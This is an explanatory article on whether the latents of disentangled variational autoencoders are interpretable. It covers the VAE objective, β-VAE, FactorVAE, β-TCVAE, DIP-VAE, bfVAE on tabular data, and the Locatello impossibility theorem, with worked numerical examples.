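# Are the latents of disentangled variational autoencoders interpretable to humans? Visual evidence, attribution methods and user studies

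## What is a variational autoencoder, and what does it mean to interpret its latents?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a few numbers called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a way to fit models with hidden variables to large data sets. Researchers have since used it to generate images, compress measurements and look for structure in unlabelled data.

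The structure a VAE finds is useful only if a person can say what a latent stands for. Researchers who train VAEs on sensor readings or medical records often report that one latent tracks a real condition, such as a machine's voltage or a patient's diagnosis. These claims are hard to check because nobody has a full list of the factors that made the data vary, which is why much of the evidence comes from small synthetic images.

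The usual dataset is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), in which each image shows one white shape on a black background. It contains every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (Matthey and colleagues count colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white.) Shape, size, rotation and the two positions are the generative factors, meaning the properties that were varied to create the images.

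### One image through the network

In the dSprites dataset, an image of a large, tilted heart somewhat right of centre is a grid of 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 zeros and ones. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with ten latents trained on this dataset. Its encoder passes the image through four convolutional layers, which scan the grid with small filters and shrink it at each step, then through two fully connected layers of 256 units, and outputs 20 numbers. Ten are means, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_{10}$, and ten are the logarithms of standard deviations, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{10}$.

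So the encoder does not assign the heart a single point. It assigns each latent a bell curve, a Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. This is the posterior, the spread of latent values that goes with this particular image. To get a definite value, the network adds noise:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the fourth latent has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for our heart, and the draw happens to be −0.6. Then $z_4 = 0.7$. The decoder, which has the encoder's layers in reverse order, takes the ten drawn values and outputs 4,096 probabilities, one for each pixel being white. On the next pass the same heart gets a different draw. If the fourth latent carries horizontal position, the rebuilt heart jitters from side to side, and a smaller $\sigma_4$ would steady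 it.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the images:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\ln p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ its latents, $\phi$ the encoder's weights and $\theta$ the decoder's. The posterior is $q_\phi(z|x)$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over draws of $z$ from the posterior, and $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to exactly these pixels. The prior, $p(z)$, is the same for every image, and under it the latents are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most papers flip the signs and minimise a loss, which is the reconstruction error plus the divergence $D_{KL}$.

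For black-and-white images the reconstruction term is a sum over pixels,

$$\ln p_\theta(x|z) = \sum_i \big[x_i \ln y_i + (1-x_i)\ln(1-y_i)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is the true pixel (1 for white) and $y_i$ the decoder's probability of white. A white pixel with $y_i = 0.9$ adds −0.11 to the sum; with $y_i = 0.1$ it adds −2.30. A heart that comes out a few pixels too far left therefore does badly along both edges, and Burgess and colleagues argue that the network gains more from encoding position than from any other factor. The term contains no notion of size, position or anything else a person would name. It only compares pixels.

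The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is the average log ratio of the posterior density to the prior density, taken over draws from the posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Kingma and Welling derived the whole objective as a lower bound on $\ln p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model. The bound is lower than $\ln p_\theta(x)$ by the divergence between $q_\phi(z|x)$ and the exact posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, which is intractable for a neural decoder. Their aim was to fit a probability distribution, so any meaning a person finds in a plain VAE's latents is a side effect.

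### What a latent costs

Because the posterior and the prior are both Gaussian and both treat the latents separately, the divergence is a sum with one term per latent. Kingma and Welling give the solution, which for latent $j$ comes to

$$D_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

For our heart's fourth latent, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, that is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.82 nats. The distance of the mean from zero accounts for 0.50 of it and the narrowness of the curve for the other 0.32. Some other settings, for comparison:

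| Mean | Standard deviation | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.014 | 3.77 |

Only the top row has zero divergence. A latent that matches that row for every image is pure noise, since its value doesn't depend on the input. But a latent with nonzero divergence doesn't necessarily carry information, because one with mean 1 for *every* image would have a divergence of half a nat and still carry none. Burgess and colleagues therefore treat the average divergence as an upper bound on the information that passes through, rather than a measurement of it.

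### Informative and collapsed latents

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) calls a latent informative if its average divergence over the data exceeds a chosen threshold, and collapsed if that average is negligible. The latents of trained networks tend to fall clearly into one of these two groups. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) calls this split a "polarized regime", in which some latents have high precision, while the others have means near 0 and variances near 1 and do not affect the decoder's output.

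In *disentangled vae*, a small public replication on dSprites, five of the ten latents have variances between 0.89 and 0.95. With means near zero, each contributes less than 0.003 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. The other five are informative, with variances below 0.004. The narrowest, at 0.0002, contributes almost 3.8 nats even when its mean is zero. These five are labelled horizontal position, vertical position, "Scale?", "Rotation" and "Rotation?". dSprites also has five factors, but the latents do not match them one to one, because rotation takes up two latents and shape has none of its own.

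Whether a latent collapses depends on the balance between the two terms of the objective. The divergence term pulls each standard deviation towards 1 with a force that Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, writes as $1/\sigma - \sigma$, which is 1.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0 at $\sigma = 1$. Only the reconstruction term can oppose this pull. If changing the latent barely changes the pixels, the reconstruction term exerts almost no force, and the latent's distribution moves towards the prior.

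A VAE can omit a real factor of the images when its divergence is limited. Burgess and colleagues passed the true dSprites factors through noisy channels and gradually raised the total divergence from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructed images had the right position and nothing else. Size was also correct at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation only at 23.8. (Identifying one of 737,280 images takes just 13.5 nats, so the divergence can be a loose upper bound on the information the latents carry.) A network with a lower limit would have dropped rotation, even though rotation is as much a property of the images as position.

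The training recipe also affects how many latents collapse. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a threshold for collapse. Collapse sets in when the decoder's variance (the amount of noise the model assumes in its outputs) exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix (the variance along the direction in which the data vary most). Demisse changed only how noise enters the sampling step and cut the number of collapsed latents from 16 to 1 on a black-and-white version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The number of informative latents therefore depends on both the data and the recipe, and is not a count of the factors at work in the world.

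The line between informative and collapsed latents is not always sharp. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, describe mixed latents, which are informative for some inputs and collapsed for others. In a set of face photographs, a latent for the tint of people's glasses might behave this way. They also found that collapsed latents, once rescaled, gave small but consistent gains on later classification tasks, so "collapsed" is best read as carrying very little information.

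### Independent, disentangled, interpretable

Whether a latent is informative, what it encodes, and whether people can understand it are three separate questions, but papers often answer the last two together. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) present a VAE with a heavier weight on the divergence as a way to discover "interpretable factorised latent representations", where "factorised" means independent. They use one score to measure both independence and interpretability. They justify this by the score's use of a simple linear classifier, and no person took part in the measurement.

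Latents are *independent* when their values, taken over the whole data set, carry no information about one another. One could check this from the latent values, without looking at an image. The standard VAE has a weaker property by construction, which is easy to confuse with this one. Its noise $\epsilon_j$ is independent across latents, but the means can still rise and fall together from one image to the next.

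Latents are *disentangled* when each responds to one generative factor and does not change when the other factors do. Checking this directly requires knowing the factors' values, which are included in dSprites but not in a hospital database.

A latent is *interpretable* when a person can state its meaning and then use it to predict or control what the model does, so testing interpretability requires human participants. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) measure interpretability by how well users perform a task with the model. They knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with human understanding.

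Latents can easily be independent without being disentangled. If all ten latents collapse, for example, each is just noise, independent of the others and unrelated to any generative factor. In a less trivial case, Higgins and colleagues note that two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), project data onto independent axes that do not generally line up with the generative factors. In their test on dSprites, a linear classifier had to identify from the latents which factor pairs of images had in common. It was right 42% of the time with ICA components, no better than the 46% with raw pixels, but 85% of the time with PCA components.

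Latents can also be disentangled without being independent, though this case gets less attention. Suppose we remove every dSprites image that has a large shape in the left half. Size and horizontal position are then correlated, so two latents that track them accurately must be correlated too. A training penalty on dependence would push the network away from these correct latents. The problem doesn't show up in the full dataset because it contains every combination of factor values exactly once.

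A latent can encode the right factor and still be hard to interpret, as rotation shows. In the network of Higgins and colleagues, two latents encode rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine. Their values repeat after a full turn for a heart, a half turn for an ellipse and a quarter turn for a square, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Someone who knows that a latent "is rotation" and reads a value of 0.7 cannot say how the shape is tilted without knowing which shape it is. Strictly speaking, this dependence on shape is a lapse in disentanglement. But the latent would be hard to interpret even if every shape were a heart, because two different angles can have the same cosine and the reader needs the second latent to tell them apart.

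A latent also does not have to encode a single factor to be interpretable. One that shrinks a shape while moving it up the picture changes both size and position, but many viewers would call it distance and could use it straight away.

### Feature attribution as rival and check

A claim about what a latent means should be tested without relying on the visual judgment of the person making it, and feature attribution is a natural way to do this. Attribution methods, such as Shapley values, score each input to a model by how much it contributed to the output. Applied to the encoder, with one latent as the output, they rank the pixels or sensor channels by how much they affect that latent. If an engineer says that a latent represents voltage but the temperature channels score highest, the engineer needs to justify the label. Lang and colleagues use the decoder instead. They change one latent,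 decode the result, and record how much each output feature varies, because knowing that a latent is informative doesn't tell them what it encodes. Attribution is also an alternative to interpreting latents, since it doesn't need them. Someone who wants to know why a model flagged a machine as faulty can score the raw sensor readings directly, so a VAE is worth using only if its latents give a clearer or more accurate explanation than those scores do.

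## How are the latent dimensions made independent?

In a plain VAE, only the divergence term pushes the latents towards independence, by pulling each image's posterior towards a prior whose latents are independent. Since 2017 researchers have strengthened this push by modifying the training objective, usually without changing the encoder or decoder. Each new objective fixes a fault in an earlier one, usually that the network loses detail it needs to rebuild the image.

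### β-VAE: a heavier weight on the divergence

Higgins and colleagues made the simplest change. In β-VAE they multiplied the divergence by a constant β greater than 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\ln p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With β = 1 this is the plain VAE. With β = 4, the heart's fourth latent from the earlier example, which has a divergence of 0.82 nats, is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 3.28 nats. Fewer latents improve reconstruction enough to be used, and those in use carry less information.

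Burgess and colleagues showed the effect on images of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two factors over four latents. A small change in one of them usually moved the dot slightly, but at some values the dot jumped, or the decoder drew two dots. With β = 150, the network used two latents, and the dot moved smoothly along both. They argue that a heavy penalty makes the posteriors of different images overlap, so the decoder often receives a value that could equally have come from another image. The resulting errors are smallest when images with similar latent values also look similar.

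Smoothness doesn't explain why a latent should line up with a single factor. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, proved that rotating the latents leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged, provided that the encoder's noise can rotate with them. Two latents that each mix position and size would then do as well as two that separate them. In practice the noise can't rotate, because the encoder outputs a separate standard deviation for each latent and no correlations between them. Burgess and colleagues argue that this restriction aligns latents with factors, because position is worth encoding more precisely than size, and the network can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different latents. This argument doesn't cover factors that are worth encoding equally precisely, such as horizontal and vertical position.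 *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) points out that designers commonly chose separate standard deviations to save computation, not to disentangle factors.

A large β makes reconstructions blurry. Pastrana (2022), in *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, trained networks on the MNIST digits with β at 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. At every setting above 1, the reconstructed digits were blurrier than those of the plain VAE (β = 1), and at 20 they were unrecognisable.

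### A target for the divergence

Burgess and colleagues tried to avoid the blur by replacing the permanent penalty with a target, C, that rises during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\ln p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \gamma\,\big|D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\big|$$

The extra term penalises a divergence above or below the target C, so it also pushes the divergence up when it is too low. They set γ to 1,000, which kept the divergence close to C throughout, and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites (to 50 for photographs of faces). The model encodes position first, as in their experiment with the true factors, and by the end the latents can carry enough information to reconstruct a sharp image.

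The network trained on a coloured version of dSprites had one latent each for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three for colour, and two that did nothing. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. Burgess and colleagues judged these results by eye and gave no disentanglement score. For pictures of chairs, they wrote that it was unclear what the correct axes would be.

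The schedule also adds a setting that has to be chosen by hand. According to *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024), it is hard to control and might hurt disentangling when the data change. A more basic limitation is that C fixes only the total divergence, and two latents that largely duplicate each other count towards that total just as two independent ones do.

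### Splitting the divergence into three parts

To penalise dependence alone, one first has to find it inside the divergence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, did this with a short piece of algebra. It starts from the distribution of latent values over the whole data set of $N$ images, known as the aggregated posterior:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z|x_n)$$

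The latents are independent exactly when $q(z)$ equals the product of the separate distributions $q(z_j)$. The divergence is an average of $\ln q(z|x_n) - \ln p(z)$. Adding and subtracting $\ln q(z)$ and $\ln \prod_j q(z_j)$ changes nothing, and because the prior is itself a product, the terms regroup as

$$\ln\frac{q(z|x_n)}{p(z)} = \ln\frac{q(z|x_n)}{q(z)} + \ln\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \sum_j \ln\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}$$

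Averaging over all images and all draws turns each piece into a quantity that can't be negative:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n D_{KL}\big(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + TC(z) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much a draw of the latents narrows down which image it came from. It can't exceed $\ln N$, or 13.5 nats for dSprites. The total correlation $TC(z)$ measures the dependence among all the latents together and is zero only when they are independent. The last sum measures how far each latent's overall distribution is from the standard normal distribution. For example, the half nat from a latent with mean 1 for every image is entirely in this sum.

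Suppose that two latents, taken over the whole data set, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ = 0.8. For such a pair

$$TC = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.64) = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

The total correlation would be zero at ρ = 0, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Suppose also that the encoder's noise has variance 0.1 in both latents for every image, so that the means have variance 0.9. The average KL divergence from the prior is then ½(0.9 + 0.1 + 2.303 − 1) = 1.15 nats for each latent, or 2.30 for the pair. Over all images, each latent on its own matches the prior, so the last sum is zero. Total correlation accounts for 0.51 nats and mutual information for the remaining 1.79.

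Raising β from 1 to 4 adds three times 2.30, or 6.9 nats, to the penalty on this pair. Only 1.5 of those nats penalize dependence. The other 5.4 penalize information about the image, which the decoder needs. The network can reduce this part of the penalty by making its latents noisier, which is why a large β worsens reconstruction. A large β can also harm disentanglement. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that the factors cannot be recovered from latents that hold too little information about the image, so disentanglement is best at some intermediate β.

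### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE: a penalty on total correlation alone

Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, keeps the plain VAE objective and subtracts a multiple of the total correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Factor}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \gamma\, TC(z)$$

Chen and colleagues independently arrived at β-TCVAE, which puts a weight on the middle term of the split and leaves the other two at 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta\text{-TC}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(x|z)\big] - I(x;z) - \beta\, TC(z) - \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

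The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, because the plain VAE objective already includes total correlation with a weight of 1. For the pair of latents above, a β of 4 now adds a penalty of 1.5 nats instead of 6.9.

The methods differ in how they estimate total correlation. Computing it exactly at every training step is infeasible because the value of $q(z)$ at a single point is an average over every image in the data set.

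FactorVAE uses a third network, a discriminator. The encoder processes a batch of 64 images and draws latents for each. FactorVAE then shuffles each latent's values separately across the images in a second batch, so one image's horizontal position may be paired with another image's size. This removes any dependence among the latents but preserves each one's distribution. The discriminator learns to output the probability $D(z)$ that a set of latents is unshuffled, and the average of $\ln[D(z)/(1-D(z))]$ over unshuffled sets estimates the total correlation. If the latents are independent, shuffled and unshuffled sets have the same distribution, so $D(z)$ is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good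 enough to train with.

β-TCVAE needs no extra network. Chen and colleagues estimate $\ln q(z)$ from the $M$ images in the current batch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\Big[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q(z^{(i)}|x_j)\Big]$$

Here $z^{(i)}$ is a sample for the $i$-th image in the batch. A random batch would probably miss the image that $z^{(i)}$ came from, which is the one image that gives it a high density. The formula always includes that image and corrects for this with the factor $1/N$. The estimate is biased downwards, but it adds no settings to tune.

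Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites at the same reconstruction error, about 45. Their disentanglement score tests whether the factor held fixed can be identified from the latent that varies least. FactorVAE (γ = 40) averaged 0.82 and β-VAE (β = 4) averaged 0.73. Neither method reliably captured shape. On a data set of three-dimensional scenes, the two methods' best scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570).

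Chen and colleagues also obtained a better trade-off than β-VAE's. Across settings of β, averaged over 40 random starts each, lower total correlation was associated with better disentanglement, and the relation was much tighter for β-TCVAE than for β-VAE. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE found the material and, for swivel chairs, the rotation of the legs, both of which β-VAE had missed. Such subtle features take more information to encode, which a heavy penalty on mutual information discourages. However, the method is unreliable. The better half of the runs scored fairly well, but others that differed only in their random start did poorly. Runs also succeeded less often when Chen and colleagues made some head poses up to four times as common as others in a set of synthetic faces. This suggests the method may have trouble with real data, where factors rarely occur in equal proportions.

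Researchers still disagree about whether limiting the information in the latents also helps. Burgess and colleagues argue that the tight limit makes latents line up with factors. Chen and colleagues removed the mutual-information penalty and saw no significant difference. But Kim and Mnih cite an autoencoder without that penalty whose designers found it crucial to add noise to the encoder's inputs, which suggests that some limit is necessary. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the role of mutual information as controversial and addresses only total correlation, which it splits into smaller parts.

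### DIP-VAE: a penalty on covariances

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, took a cheaper route, which needs neither a discriminator nor an estimate of $q(z)$. Their DIP-VAE (the letters stand for "disentangled inferred prior") pushes the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

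$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d \sum_i (S_{ii}-1)^2$$

$S$ is the covariance matrix of the encoder's means in DIP-VAE-I and of the sampled latents in DIP-VAE-II. The first sum penalises correlated pairs, and the second prevents the network from reducing that penalty by shrinking everything towards zero.

Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose that one latent holds the sine of a shape's rotation and another the cosine, with all angles equally common. Their covariance is zero, yet knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Total correlation would penalise this pair and the covariance terms would not. (Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third-order moments for DIP-VAE-II on dSprites, which tightens the condition a little.)

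DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every latent's mean towards 1, which penalises any latent that collapses. With ten latents and five factors, some factors end up split between latents. DIP-VAE-II avoids this because it counts the encoder's noise towards the variance.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on dSprites with their SAP score, which is high when one latent predicts a factor much better than the runner-up does:

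| Method | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.081 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.550 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, $\lambda_{od}$ = 10 | 0.189 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 5 | 0.219 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 500 | 0.525 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE is presented as free of the conflict between disentangling and reconstruction, but the results support this only at the weaker settings. DIP-VAE-II came near the disentanglement score of β-VAE at β = 60 only with a penalty so strong that its reconstruction error was more than four times the plain VAE's, though still 30% below β-VAE's.

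The steep rise for β-VAE in this table seems to conflict with the results of Mathieu and colleagues, who saw no gain on dSprites from raising β. They used Kim and Mnih's score instead of SAP and report extremely high variation between random starts, so the choice of score and chance may both help explain the difference.

### Sampled latents and their means

An encoder produces two things that people call "the latents", the random draws $z$ and the means $\mu$. FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE-II penalise dependence among the draws. Researchers who go on to use a trained network usually take the means, which have no noise in them. Kumar and colleagues give the equation that connects the two:

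$$\text{Cov}(z) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Sigma(x)\big] + \text{Cov}_x\big(\mu(x)\big)$$

The noise covariance $\Sigma(x)$ is diagonal, so the covariance between two latents is the same whether it is computed from draws or from means. But the noise adds variance to the draws, which weakens their correlation. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.8 for the draws and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for the means.

The dilution is far stronger for latents that have nearly collapsed. For example, if the means of two latents have a variance of only 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 0.99, the draws have a correlation of 0.009. The total correlation of the draws is then 0.00004 nats, so a penalty on it has almost no effect, although the total correlation of the means, if they are Gaussian, is 0.83 nats. If the draws were perfectly uncorrelated, the means would be too, but training only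 brings the correlation of the draws close to zero, which can leave the means strongly correlated.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found this gap across more than 12,000 trained models, spanning six methods and seven data sets. They fitted Gaussians to the draws and to the means and computed the total correlation of each. As the penalties grew stronger, the total correlation of the draws generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly. So a researcher who plots the means of a FactorVAE can't assume they are independent just because the training objective penalised dependence.

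### bfVAE, and the case of tabular data

The objective of Lang and colleagues, bfVAE, combines the capacity target with the total-correlation penalty. It is a loss, so training minimises it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x_i|z_i)\big] + \beta\,\big|D_{KL}\big(q(z_i|x_i)\,\|\,p(z_i)\big) - C\big|\Big\} + \gamma\, TC(z)$$

The second term of the loss controls how much information passes through the latents, and the third controls how that information is distributed among them. A discriminator estimates the total correlation, as in FactorVAE. Setting γ and C to zero gives β-VAE, and setting only γ to zero gives the capacity target of Burgess and colleagues. Setting β = 1 and C = 0 gives FactorVAE's loss, which is essentially the same as β-TCVAE's. The formula doesn't cover DIP-VAE.

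Lang and colleagues argue that researchers have tuned these methods on images and that the settings don't carry over to tables. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a network can compress an image heavily and still keep the important information. The columns of a small table are much less redundant, so compressing them as heavily discards real signal. They propose a larger C with a suitably tuned β. Part of the difference may arise because the reconstruction term is a sum over features, which gives the same β more relative weight with 15 columns than with 12,288 pixel values.

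They tested bfVAE on seven data sets, two of them simulated from a known number of factors. Each cell in the table below gives the reconstruction error (lower is better), followed by their separation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when different latents affect different features. The index depends on their own tools for reading latents.

| Data | β in β-VAE | Plain VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE | bfVAE |
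|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 15 features | 0.03 | 2.18 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 2.13 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.89 |
| Simulated, 100 features | 0.05 | 1.35 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.25 | 1.28 / 0.94 | 0.39 / 0.91 |
| Football matches, 16 features | 0.03 | 3.53 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.20 | 3.49 / 0.02 | 2.84 / 0.13 |
| Gene expression, 20,264 features | 3 | 105.15 / 0.05 | 104.91 / 0.06 | 104.60 / 0.06 | 105.51 / 0.08 |
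| MNIST digits | 20 | 3.28 / 0.08 | 5.11 / 0.05 | 3.46 / 0.09 | 3.10 / 0.18 |
| CelebA faces | 150 | 10.16 / 0.03 | 19.58 / 0 | 10.36 / 0.05 | 11.07 / 0.12 |

On the small tables, the model labelled β-VAE in the comparison has a lighter penalty than a plain VAE, the reverse of what Higgins and colleagues proposed, so its poor separation on the simulated data isn't evidence against their method. The errors do support the argument about tables, because cutting β from 1 to 0.03 or 0.05 on the simulated data reduced the error by more than half, so even the plain VAE was discarding signal. Lang and colleagues did not run the small tables with a β of 20 or 150, which would have tested the claim about image settings directly. On faces, a β of 150 left only one informative latent.

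FactorVAE's reconstruction errors stay within about 6% of the plain VAE's on every data set, which agrees with the theory that penalizing total correlation does little harm to reconstruction. bfVAE's large gains on the simulated tables therefore probably come from its looser limit on divergence. The total-correlation penalty seems to separate the latents. With 100 features and six true factors, β-VAE had nine informative latents and bfVAE had six.

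The true factors are known for the simulated tables. On the smaller one, bfVAE scores highest on Kim and Mnih's metric, at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for FactorVAE and 0.84 for the plain VAE. On the larger one, β-VAE, which has a light penalty, scores 0.77, while the plain VAE scores 0.99 and the other methods score 1.00.

bfVAE does less well on the real tables. On the football data, β-VAE with its light penalty has lower error and a higher index. The same holds for a table of white wines, where β-VAE's error is 1.52 and bfVAE's is 2.03. But bfVAE has the higher index on both tables when the index is computed from regressions of the latents on the features (0.46 against 0.40 for football and 0.74 against 0.47 for wine). On gene expression, bfVAE has the highest error of the six methods tested, though by only about 1%. It also has three settings to tune, and Lang and colleagues used a different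 combination for every data set, from β = 0.05 and C = 15 on the smaller simulated table to β = 100 and C = 125 on faces.

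## Does independence give a dimension a meaning?

Suppose a VAE has learned exactly the latents its designer wanted. Over the whole data set, $z_1$ holds size and $z_2$ holds horizontal position. They are independent, and each follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new latent has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var $z_2$ − Var $z_1$) = ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. The new pair therefore has a total correlation of zero and matches the prior as well as the old one did. A new decoder can recover $z_1=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and pass them to the old decoder, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities.

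Yet neither new latent stands for size or position alone. A heart with size $z_1 = 1$ and position $z_2 = 0.4$ has $u_1 = 0.99$ and $u_2 = -0.42$. Raising $u_1$ by 1 raises size and position by 0.71 each, so the heart grows and moves right. Raising $u_2$ makes it shrink and move right.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem isn't peculiar to Gaussians. Their theorem assumes two or more factors whose joint density is a product, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that the factors are independent. Infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ then have both of these properties:

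- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, so its components are also independent.
- $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$, so a change in any one factor changes every component of $f(z)$.

The proof constructs $f$ by reducing every case to the Gaussian one. It replaces each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables, and then converts each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. It multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, which again gives independent standard Gaussians, and then reverses the two conversions. Every step except the multiplication treats the coordinates separately, so by the chain rule $\partial f_i/\partial z_j$ is $A_{ij}$ times nonzero numbers. There are infinitely many such matrices, and each gives a different $f$.

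For example, a shape whose size is at the 84th percentile and whose position is at the median has Gaussian values of 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles. This works whatever the original distributions of size and position were.

A data set generated from $z$ could equally have come from $f(z)$, through a decoder that undoes $f$ first. Latents that match $z$ perfectly are completely entangled with respect to $f(z)$, and we cannot tell from the images alone whether $z$ or $f(z)$ generated them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data would not help.

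Most replies to the theorem start from the fact that it puts no restriction on how factors turn into images. Real images come from particular processes, and a particular kind of network may reach some solutions more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. They conclude that disentangling without labels requires a model with such a bias and data that suit that bias.

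Dropping the assumption of independent factors does not by itself remove the ambiguity. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that it affects any model whose prior is the same for every input, whether or not that prior makes the latents independent.

### Random seeds and the choice of a model

The 12,000 models that Locatello and colleagues used to compare draws with means also show how much this matters in practice. They trained each method on each data set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength. Every network had the same architecture and ten latents. The data sets included dSprites, three variants of it with coloured shapes or altered backgrounds, and pictures of cars (Cars3D). They rated each network with six disentanglement scores, which compare latents with known factors.

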